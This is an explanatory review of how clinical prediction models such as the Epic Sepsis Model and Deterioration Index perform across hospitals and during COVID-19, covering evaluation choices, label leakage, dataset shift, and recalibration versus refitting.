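*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 without fine-tuning at Tufts Medicine, which runs three hospitals in and around Boston. The study analysed 31,951 hospitalisations during which staff did not see the model's scores and so could not be influenced by them. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86, which is within the range of the four systems that had fine-tuned the model and at the top of the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. By AUROC, the usual measure, the model transferred well to hospitals whose outcomes had not been used to train it.

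Then Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same scores in another way, and the AUROC was 0.62.

The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers must choose which of a patient's scores to use. In the first analysis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed sepsis. In the second analysis, they started two hours after admission. For each hour of the stay from then on, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for every hour and averaged the results.

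The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from six false alerts for every true one to 24. Many hospitals mute the alert for hours after it fires to reduce interruptions for staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, possibly because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

The first analysis overstates the model's performance in several ways. It does not count a false alarm on the second day if the patient develops sepsis on the fourth. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. Almost three quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and scores crossed the threshold far more often in the first two hours than later. This pattern does not improve the model's results in the hour-by-hour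 analysis, which compares patients at the same point in their stay.

Other studies found smaller drops. At the four health systems with fine-tuned models, the AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which a locally trained version reached 0.84 over eight hours. Local training may partly explain the smaller drops, but the hospitals and counting methods also differed.

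Both analyses are reasonable. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch needs to know whether the model identifies the right people at some point in their stay. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse who has just received an alert, because she needs to know what the current score implies about the next few hours.

### When a model learns the care process

Version 1 of the Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate tests when they suspect sepsis, and these orders enter the record before the patient meets the formal criteria. The model's score then rises, so a patient with a high score may well have sepsis, but the doctor already suspects it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the predictors include information that depends on the outcome being predicted.

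In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such information. For 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, they recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers then measured accuracy using each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time, and moved that cutoff earlier.

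| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. When the researchers excluded only the scores after the first blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53.

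These numbers are AUROCs. An AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, in which the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher risk score. Later accounts have often misreported the numbers. A University of Michigan press release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), turned 0.87 and 0.62 into percentages of the time that the model was correct. Mirugwe (2026) writes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, and gives the second figure as 63%. The alert caught 79% of sepsis patients over the whole stay, and 38% before they met the sepsis criteria.

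The evidence does not fully support Mirugwe's conclusion that the Epic model had learned clinicians' suspicion and not physiology, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. Less data is available: the median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate this difficulty from the Epic model's dependence on what clinicians did, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, with no information about current orders. When they restricted it to the period before treatment, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. If the simple model is a fair comparison, more than half of the Epic model's loss came from the difficulty of early prediction, and the rest from its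 dependence on what clinicians did.

An Epic spokesperson also responded to the study, telling Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*) that organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model helped their patients. The model could have helped those patients even if the Michigan figures are right. If staff at another hospital are slower to suspect sepsis or act on a suspicion, an alert that passes on one doctor's suspicion to the rest of the team might still speed up treatment.

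Newer models depend less on the staff's behaviour. When the researchers at the four health systems counted only version 2's scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found no fall in AUROC under two of its three definitions of sepsis when scores after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics were excluded. Excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem through their choice of predictors and their definition of when sepsis begins.

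Both of these evaluations depend on clinicians in a way that is harder to remove, because they count a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspected a patient's sepsis, she counts as not having it, and a model that flagged her would be marked wrong.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

Models that read images can also learn patterns from the care process, although how they do so is harder to see. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from some hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on outside images than on new images from the hospitals where they had been trained. The networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray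 came from with almost perfect accuracy. Pneumonia was much more common in some of these systems than in others, so recognising the hospital helped to predict the disease.

An invented example shows how much a shortcut like this can raise a model's AUROC. Suppose a test set has X-rays of 1,000 patients from each of two hospitals, and 300 patients at the first and 10 at the second have pneumonia. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low one. The first hospital has 97% of the patients with pneumonia, and the second has 59% of those without it. If we pair each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't, the one with pneumonia scores higher in 57% of pairs, and another 42% are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore a respectable 0.78, but within either hospital it is 0.5, so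 the model is no better than chance at identifying which patients there have pneumonia.

Other cues have caused similar problems. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on the scanner type and on which technician took the image, and skin cancer software that surgeons' pen marks could mislead. Mirugwe cites 2024 research in which chest X-ray models learned to predict a patient's race, sex and age, and used them as shortcuts to a diagnosis.

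Testing a model on held-out images from the hospitals that supplied its training data does not reveal a shortcut, because those images contain the same cues. Collecting more images from those hospitals doesn't help either.

### How much accuracy do models usually lose?

In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng reviewed 86 radiology algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Most (81%) were less accurate there than on data from their original source, but only about a quarter lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The review could not include algorithms that nobody had tested on outside data, and those may be worse.

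*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. Models trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners, or from one imaging protocol, lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC on images from another. Mirugwe describes a much larger decline in an algorithm for diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity was 87% in validation but 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures. Its specificity in those clinics was as low as 14%, which means it flagged up to 86% of patients without the disease.

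Some of these losses do not mean that a model's predictions have become wrong. Even a model that gives every patient the correct risk can have a lower AUROC at a new hospital if the patients there differ less in risk. If 900 of 1,000 patients at a community hospital have a 1% risk of sepsis and 100 have a 20% risk, such a model has an AUROC of 0.80. At a referral centre that receives only sicker people, half with a 10% risk and half with a 20% risk, its AUROC is 0.60. A similar effect may explain why version 2 of the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts overall but 0.75 among patients over 69, who are more alike in their risk. Researchers have to check calibration to find out whether the risks themselves are wrong.

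Models for schizophrenia did much worse in new settings, and differences in patient mix are unlikely to account for all of the drop. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from several independent trials to predict how patients would respond to antipsychotic drugs. Their models were accurate for patients in the trial they were trained on but did no better than chance in the other trials. Training on several trials together did not improve predictions for the one left out.

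This result challenges the view that variety in the training data will solve the problem. All the patients had the same diagnosis and received the same class of drugs, under protocols stricter than ordinary hospital care. However, the result may reflect the nature of schizophrenia as much as the limits of prediction models. Sepsis changes blood pressure, breathing and blood chemistry in much the same way everywhere, which gives a model something stable to learn. If nothing psychiatrists record at the start of treatment has a stable relationship with the patient's response, a model can only learn the peculiarities of each trial.

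### What differs between hospitals

Finlayson and colleagues wrote clinicians a list of common causes of dataset shift, divided into three groups. The table gives some of their examples.

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Measuring devices | A more sensitive troponin test detects tiny amounts of this heart-damage marker, so a positive result means something different |
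| | Coding systems | A hospital moves to a new edition of the international disease codes, with different definitions |
| | Record software | A routine update changes the definition of a variable without anyone intending it |
| Population and setting | Patients | An urban hospital takes over rural practices |
| | Treatment | Statins make older predictions of heart disease inaccurate |
| | Season or new disease | A model relies too much on the usual timing of influenza |
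| Behaviour | Payment | Hospitals document sepsis more often when it is better reimbursed |
| | Clinical practice | A new set of standard orders changes which tests staff request, and when |
| | Patients' choices | People with few or no symptoms ask for tests after a celebrity's diagnosis |
| | The model itself | Radiologists rely on mammography software and miss more cancers |

Most of these causes are changes in how people measure, record, treat or pay for disease, and few are changes in its biology. Even with the same patients, a software update can harm a model's performance as much as unfamiliar kinds of patients or infections, which are what clinicians tend to imagine when they say that a model fails on new patients.

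Hospital staff also know about many of the causes in advance. Laboratory staff know when their troponin test changes, and finance staff know when payment rules change. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals set up a committee to collect such information, and that clinicians report patients who differ from those they usually see. One of their examples is visitors from another country, which would include the Singapore tourist. They also suggest that before a hospital adopts a model, it run the model without showing clinicians the scores, and compare those scores with what happens to patients.

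### Is it enough for a model to work where it is used?

Some researchers think the search for models that work everywhere is misguided. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) argues that a broad demand for generalisability can make people overlook models that would be useful in one place. On this view, a model's purpose is to help with patient care, and a model that does so at one hospital is no less useful there if it fails at another.

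A local model can use local habits, as the model that relied on prescriptions did in the invented dementia example. The results for the Epic model also support local testing, since nobody could have worked out from Emory's threshold of 37 that Michigan needed 14. Even four fine-tuned versions of one model had AUROCs that differed by 0.10.

But a local test can mislead as badly as an external one. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87 in one test and 0.47 in another, both on the University of Michigan's own patients. A hospital that measured only the first would have concluded that the model worked well there. Training on local data could make this problem worse, because the model can learn how that hospital's own doctors behave when they suspect sepsis.

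Most of the changes that Finlayson and colleagues list can also happen within a single hospital. Michigan switched off the Epic model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed what a fever was likely to indicate. A model that depends on one type of scanner will fail at a hospital that uses another type, and it will fail at its own hospital when the radiology department switches to a different one. Testing a model elsewhere is therefore useful even to a hospital that will never share it, because the test can reveal a weakness before it harms the hospital's own patients. The schizophrenia models are the extreme case, because each was accurate in its own trial but any future patients will come from outside that trial.

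Small hospitals also have few cases with which to test or build a model. At MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%, a hospital with 10,000 visits a year would see about 180 cases of sepsis. That is enough for a rough check of a model built elsewhere but very little for building a new one with dozens of predictors, so the hospital will probably have to adjust an existing model.

Advocates of local models are right that a hospital needs to know how a model performs on its own patients before using it. The hospital has to count only predictions that arrive early enough to change what staff do, and measure performance again when its equipment, patients or practices change. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly use sepsis prediction tools without first validating them on their own patients.

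## What happened to clinical models when COVID-19 arrived?

In early 2020, hospitals began to admit patients with a disease that no model had been trained on. They also cancelled planned operations, and people with minor injuries stayed at home, so the mix of patients without COVID-19 changed too. Most of the pre-pandemic models that researchers have checked ranked patients by risk about as well as before or slightly worse. But one of them produced so many more alerts that a hospital switched it off.

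### Sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals

The University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts in four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

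| Days from the first case to the start of the week | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the three weeks after the first case, hospitals had 35% fewer inpatients and 43% more alerts than in the three weeks before it. The share of patients with alerts was generally higher at larger hospitals and varied among smaller ones.

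Some of the rise in the share comes from cancelling planned surgery, because people who come in for it are usually healthier than other inpatients. But the cancellations can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would equal only 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients or different illnesses. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care.

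The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Because the model was locked, the rise in alerts must have come from changes in the patients' records. It doesn't show whether a patient with a given score was more or less likely to have sepsis than before.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* calls the Michigan alerts spurious and attributes them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. One of its authors chaired the committee that switched off the model, so the paper is a first-hand account of the decision, but it gives no accuracy figures. The explanation is plausible because many patients with a fever in April 2020 had a virus. But viruses can also cause sepsis, and some of the alerts may have identified dangerously ill patients. As Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals had designed their response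 to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong care.

### An emergency department in Southampton

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a model that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient from its emergency department. The model makes this prediction when a nurse first assesses the patient. The researchers trained it with gradient boosting on 40,309 visits from April 2019 onward to Southampton General Hospital in England. The hospital was not using the model, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care.

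The AUROC was 0.856 on 37,367 later visits before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020, and 0.826 on 4,726 visits between then and the end of April. The researchers could not detect any loss of performance in the first weeks of the pandemic, in March, although patients were already behaving differently. The 0.856 includes the weeks just before lockdown, but they are too few to change it much.

The patients had changed a great deal. Emergency visits across England's health service were 57% lower in April 2020 than a year earlier. In Southampton, fewer people walked in with wounds and other injuries, and those who came were older and more likely to need a hospital bed. The distribution of patient characteristics and the frequency of the outcome had both shifted. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether the risk for patients with the same characteristics had also shifted. The loss of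 the obviously minor cases could by itself have lowered the AUROC.

At a threshold that caught 75% of admissions, the model produced more false alarms among patients who went home. Its average precision (the positive predictive value averaged over many thresholds) still rose, but only because admission had become more common. A hospital that monitored this measure alone would have thought the model was improving.

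At first, the hospital's records had no category for COVID-19. Staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult", but they recorded more vital signs and chose more specific entries in another field, such as very low blood oxygen. The model could use these because it had learned from earlier patients how they related to admission. When the hospital later added a COVID-19 category, the model had never encountered it, so the software would treat that field as missing, and the more accurate diagnosis could give the model less information than the vague complaint had.

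### Surgical deaths in Munich

Two studies from one university hospital in Munich examined models that predict before surgery whether a patient will die in hospital. The first, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), trained a gradient boosting model (XGBoost) and a neural network on patients who had non-cardiac surgery before April 2020, then tested both on four later periods without changing them.

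| Period | Patients | Deaths | AUROC, XGBoost | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 to March 2020 | 107,468 | 883 | 0.951 | 0.942 |
| April to May 2020 (first wave) | 2,251 | 22 | 0.914 | 0.914 |
| June to September 2020 | 6,504 | 61 | 0.931 | 0.907 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 (second wave) | 12,112 | 125 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| June to October 2021 | 8,042 | 65 | 0.944 | 0.899 |

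XGBoost recovered almost completely without retraining, while the neural network's results went up and down. The figures in the first row come from a random fifth of the earlier patients, a group the researchers had kept out of training. That is an easier test than predicting for a later period, so the table may exaggerate the fall in the first wave.

The size of the fall is also uncertain because there were only 22 deaths. The 95% confidence interval for XGBoost in the first wave runs from 0.871 to 0.957, which includes the earlier value. The change in false alarms is clearer because it is calculated from thousands of survivors. At a fixed threshold, the model flagged 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% during the first wave.

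The second study used a fairer baseline. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained their models on 102,666 cases from before 2020 and compared the models' performance in January to March 2020 with their performance in April and May. Software that builds models automatically produced 269 of them from six families of methods. Their average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. Stacked ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, were the most accurate in both periods, at 0.95 and 0.91. The one regression model was simpler but declined by a similar amount, from 0.94 to 0.90.

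Researchers trained another 380 models to test three precautions that a developer could have taken before the pandemic: giving older records less weight, training only on the latest six months, and putting all numerical measurements on a common scale. None prevented the loss. The failure of the first two is unsurprising, since records from late 2019 were no more like those from April 2020 than records from 2016 were.

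The number of models makes this evidence look stronger than it is. All of them were tested on the same 2,251 first-wave patients, with the same 22 deaths, as the models in the first study. If those patients happened to be hard to rank by risk, all the models would do badly.

Both studies also report large falls in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure similar to Southampton's average precision. In the first study it halved for XGBoost, from 0.144 to 0.074. When deaths are few, this measure is very sensitive to the top of the ranking. With 22 deaths, a death ranked first contributes 1/22, or 0.045, but if the first death is in tenth place, it contributes a tenth as much. Moving one patient could therefore account for more than half of the reported fall.

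Covariate shift is the most likely explanation for any real loss in performance. First-wave patients were older and more seriously ill, and 23% were emergencies, up from 18%. Their death rate was 1.0%, close to the earlier 0.8%. Kagerbauer and colleagues also see signs of concept shift, because the best models in the first wave mostly relied on different variables from the earlier best models. This is weak evidence, because with 269 models and only 22 deaths, luck partly determines which models come out best.

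### A warning score that had never seen the disease

The Southampton and Munich studies tested models on all patients who came in, with or without COVID-19. The Epic Deterioration Index provides a more direct test of how a model performs on a new disease. It scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes to warn that they may soon need intensive care or die. Epic built it on data from 2012 to 2016, and hundreds of American hospitals had it when the pandemic began. Many used it for COVID-19 patients, although nobody had published an independent test of it in any patients.

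*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) tested the deterioration index on 392 hospital stays for COVID-19 at the University of Michigan between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of these stays, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. Clinicians did not see the scores. The index's AUROC was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84), similar to what other studies had found for rival scores in patients without COVID-19.

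Two deterioration scores also performed no worse on COVID-19 patients than on earlier patients at the same hospital. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) tested how well each score predicted deterioration in the next 24 hours. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.763 in patients from 2019 and 0.803 in patients with COVID-19. The AUROC of PICTURE, which the researchers had trained on the hospital's records from 2014 to 2018, rose from 0.819 to 0.849. The definitions of deterioration differed slightly between the two groups, so the small gains may not be real.

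These results show that a model can keep working when a new disease appears. An important reason is probably that these models rely on signs of failing organs, which are dangerous whatever the cause. In COVID-19 patients, PICTURE's scores depended mainly on fast breathing, a need for a lot of oxygen, low blood oxygen and reduced consciousness. The Deterioration Index uses similar measurements. A sepsis model has a harder task because it must predict a particular kind of illness from signs that other illnesses share.

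The choice of outcome may also have helped. Singh and colleagues counted 103 cases of deterioration, and in 88 of them the patient received intensive care. Doctors decide on intensive care partly by looking at oxygen levels and breathing, so a score based on the same signs will predict those decisions well for any disease. Cummings and colleagues had deliberately left most treatments out of PICTURE, reasoning that patterns of care change between diseases and hospitals.

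The Deterioration Index ranked patients well but worked poorly as an alarm. At a threshold of 68.8, 74% of the flagged patients deteriorated, but the index missed 61% of those who did. Patients deteriorated in 26% of the COVID-19 stays, compared with the 4% that Cummings and colleagues found in 2019. At a rate of 4%, only about 25% of the patients flagged by the same alarm would deteriorate. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that suitable thresholds may differ between COVID-19 and other conditions.

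They also found that the scores were too high if read as probabilities. No one can tell whether COVID-19 caused this, because there was no earlier published test for comparison, and Epic may never have intended the scores as probabilities.

The index was not especially weak in COVID-19 patients either. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and found that the index ranked them acceptably at single moments but poorly over whole hospital stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUROC of 0.79 for the index over 542,983 hospital encounters. According to the review, both COVID-19 results call for caution because a sample restricted to one disease may be unrepresentative. For instance, Singh and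 colleagues had to leave out 215 admissions that went straight to intensive care.

### Why ranking can survive when alerts do not

The number of alerts can rise while the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a ward has five patients with sepsis scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and only the last has bacterial sepsis. If a score of 6 or higher triggers an alert, there is one alert, and it is correct. Now suppose all five catch a virus that causes fever and fast breathing and adds 4 to each score. The scores become 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12, so there are four alerts, three of them false. The patient with bacterial sepsis still has the highest score, so the AUROC is 1 both times.

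If only the four patients without bacterial sepsis catch the virus, they score 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the patient with sepsis scores 8. One patient without sepsis then ranks above the patient with sepsis, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. Real hospitals in 2020 were between these cases, since the virus affected some patients and not others. A model's AUROC could therefore fall a little while its false alarms increased a lot.

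The remedies differ too. In the first case, raising the threshold to 10 restores a single, correct alert. In the second, any threshold low enough to flag the patient with sepsis also flags somebody else, so the model would need another predictor, such as a test for the virus.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Hospitals can count alerts without waiting to learn what happens to patients. At the 24 hospitals, the weekly average had stayed between 863 and 983 alerts a day since before the pandemic. It first rose above that range two weeks after the first case. Michigan paused its alerts a week or two later, so its nurses noticed the problem almost as soon as anyone could have detected it by counting alerts.

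Other early signals are harder to interpret. Duckworth and colleagues tracked how much each measurement contributed to the Southampton model's predictions. Breathing rate's contribution rose in March 2020, before any measurable loss of accuracy, but it had also risen in December 2019, probably because of influenza, while accuracy remained stable. A hospital could treat such a rise as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that the predictions were wrong.

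Measuring the drop in performance took longer, and how long depended on the outcome being predicted. Emergency department staff know within hours whether a patient has been admitted. Southampton's 39 days of data after lockdown were enough to estimate the AUROC to within about 0.01. For the Deterioration Index, ten weeks of COVID-19 admissions gave a margin of error of 0.05. An earlier analysis of 174 patients, cited by Cummings and colleagues, had a margin of 0.08, too wide to distinguish a fairly good model from a poor one.

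Deaths after surgery accumulated most slowly. At the rates in the Munich data, the hospital would have reached 100 deaths since the start of April only in about November 2020. By then the mix of operations had largely returned to normal and the old XGBoost model had regained most of its accuracy. Andonov and colleagues also retrained models with first-wave data. The new models did worse than the old ones over the following summer, although the small number of deaths makes that comparison uncertain as well.

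## How much new data does a model need to adapt to a changed setting?

The amount of new data needed depends on how much of the model has to change. A hospital that needs to correct only the overall level of risk has to estimate one number, and about 100 patients with the outcome the model predicts, such as death or sepsis, are enough to get it roughly right. Re-estimating every weight takes far more of these patients. The hospital usually has to wait for them, because patients without the outcome are rarely scarce.

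### How long is the wait for 100 events?

The wait in years for 100 patients with the outcome is 100 / (admissions per year × share of patients with the outcome). The table applies this formula to an imaginary hospital with 10,000 admissions a year. The shares come from *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024), which covers inpatients at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

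| Outcome | Share of patients | Events per year | Wait for 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, SickKids | 16.1% | 1,611 | 3 weeks |
| Death in hospital, Boston | 3.6% | 363 | 3 months |
| Death in hospital, SickKids | 0.57% | 57 | 21 months |
| Low blood sodium, SickKids | 0.24% | 24 | 4 years |

Staff must also wait for each outcome to become known, which adds 30 days if the model predicts readmission within a month.

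A temporary change may end before a hospital has enough events, such as deaths, to update its model. In Munich, for example, only 22 surgical patients died during the first COVID-19 wave.

### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's final score and leaves the rest of the model alone. To recalibrate a logistic regression, the hospital takes the sum s that the model calculates for each patient and fits a new formula to its own patients:

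ln(new odds) = a + c × s

The smallest update fixes c at 1 and estimates only a, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* calls this an intercept update. An overall slope update also estimates c, which multiplies all the original weights.

Suppose again that a new treatment halves mortality and that most patients had a predicted risk of about 20%. Their risk falls to about 10%, so their odds of death fall from 0.25 to 0.111, and a is ln(0.111/0.25), or −0.81. This correction makes the average prediction about right. But it lowers a prediction of 50% only to 31%, while that patient's true risk is now 25%.

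Adjusting the slope c corrects predictions that are too extreme, as they often are in an overfitted model. With c at 0.7 and a at 0, a prediction of 80% becomes 73% and one of 5% becomes 11%. The hospital would normally estimate a at the same time, so that the average prediction stays correct.

The precision of an intercept update depends almost entirely on the number of events. For a rare outcome, the standard error of a is roughly 1/√(number of events). The 95% margin is about twice that:

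| Events | Margin for a | Possible error in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.39 | A factor of 1.5 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | A factor of 1.2 |
| 400 | ±0.10 | A factor of 1.1 |

A hundred events would therefore easily reveal a treatment that halves mortality, but not one that reduces it by a tenth.

Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks patients, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It could correct the Epic Deterioration Index's scores for COVID-19 patients, which were too high when read as probabilities, but it could not have improved how poorly version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients at Michigan.

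A simple correction, such as a new intercept, also works poorly when individual predictors have different effects in the new patients than in the old ones. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple corrections are difficult in this case, and that researchers may have to re-estimate the effects one by one. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a model built from a small sample may need more than a new intercept even if nothing has changed, because it was probably overfitted.

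### When refitting makes a model worse

Refitting re-estimates every weight from the new data. If the new sample is small, the result can be worse than the outdated model.

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026) tested recalibrating or refitting a screening score with between 250 and 4,000 labelled records from a later survey. Refitting with 250 records lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043 in all four survey years, compared with leaving the score alone. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by about 0.005.

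The 250 records typically included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. Suppose 25 people attempted suicide, and about half of them had some risk factor, as did half of everyone else. The estimated odds ratio for that risk factor could easily be double or half the true value. Refitting the model introduces this kind of error into every weight, while updating the intercept introduces it into only one number.

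Using recent data did not reliably solve the problem either. When the researchers built the score from one survey and tested it on the next, the AUROC was always between 0.854 and 0.865. The predicted odds were nearly right for 2019, but off by about 14% for 2021 and 15% in the opposite direction for 2023. A model built from the latest survey can still misjudge risk in the next one if attempts become more or less common in between.

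*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that every form of updating improved overall performance compared with none, though another study seems to disagree about whether to update at all. Refitting never performed better than recalibration, and often needed much more data to perform as well. The same was true of a procedure that uses statistical tests to decide how much of the model to change.

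In the simulations of *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023), updating worsened calibration when the event rate was constant, because the updated models were responding to chance variation. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, the calibration of the model without updates worsened at each step, and updating helped. Whether to update therefore depends on whether the setting has really changed, and a hospital needs patient outcomes to find out. Under the reporting guidance on clustered data, researchers should measure a model's performance on the new patients before they alter it. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* reports that the general advice for small samples is not to update the model.

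Bayesian updating is a compromise that treats the old weights as a starting estimate and adjusts them only as far as the new data justify. In the 2023 simulation with a falling event rate, doing this every three months gave the best intercepts, but the other updating methods came within 0.02 of them, and the choice of method mattered less than whether the model was updated.

Some changes still require a larger revision. *Learning from drops* (2026), a review of blood tests for cancer, suggests recalibrating a model that still ranks patients well, re-estimating some or all of its weights when the relationship between predictors and the outcome has changed, and adding predictors when useful new information becomes available.

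### Moving a model between seven Toronto hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning (further training on local patients) with data on 143,049 general medical ward patients at five academic and two community hospitals in Toronto. The neural network used 91 features, such as laboratory results, transfusions and age, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

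Models trained at the academic hospitals worked at the community hospitals, but those trained at the community hospitals did not work well at the academic ones. The 2025 paper gives no overall figure for the drop in performance, but an earlier version from 2023, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts*, reports that AUROC fell by 4.0% when models moved from community to academic hospitals and by 1.1% in the other direction.

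The mix of illnesses probably explains part of the difference. In the earlier version, the largest fall was among patients with tumours, who were more common at the academic hospitals. Training data from those hospitals included many such patients as well as the kinds that community hospitals treat. Adding diagnosis codes reduced the 4.0% loss to 0.9%, which fits this explanation, but it also widened the gaps in accuracy between patients with different diagnoses.

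To fine-tune a model, the researchers froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on patients from the target hospital. Judging by the network's stated dimensions, this changed about 130 of roughly 250,000 weights. Fine-tuning this way resembles refitting a logistic regression whose predictors are the 128 numbers that the frozen layers calculate for each patient.

Fine-tuning a model from hospitals of the same type improved predictions at every hospital except hospital 2, where the best model was one trained without data from hospital 3. A likely reason, based on the study's earlier version, is that palliative care meant something different at these two hospitals, even though they are in the same city. At hospital 2, 56 of the 207 patients in palliative care died during their stay (27%), compared with 313 of 363 at hospital 3 (86%). Because of this concept shift, data from one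 hospital gave a misleading estimate of risk at the other.

For this reason, more data from elsewhere did not always help. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04, while training only on community hospitals raised it by about 0.05 at those hospitals. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.04, so the two gains may not really differ. But fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data consistently made predictions worse at the academic hospitals.

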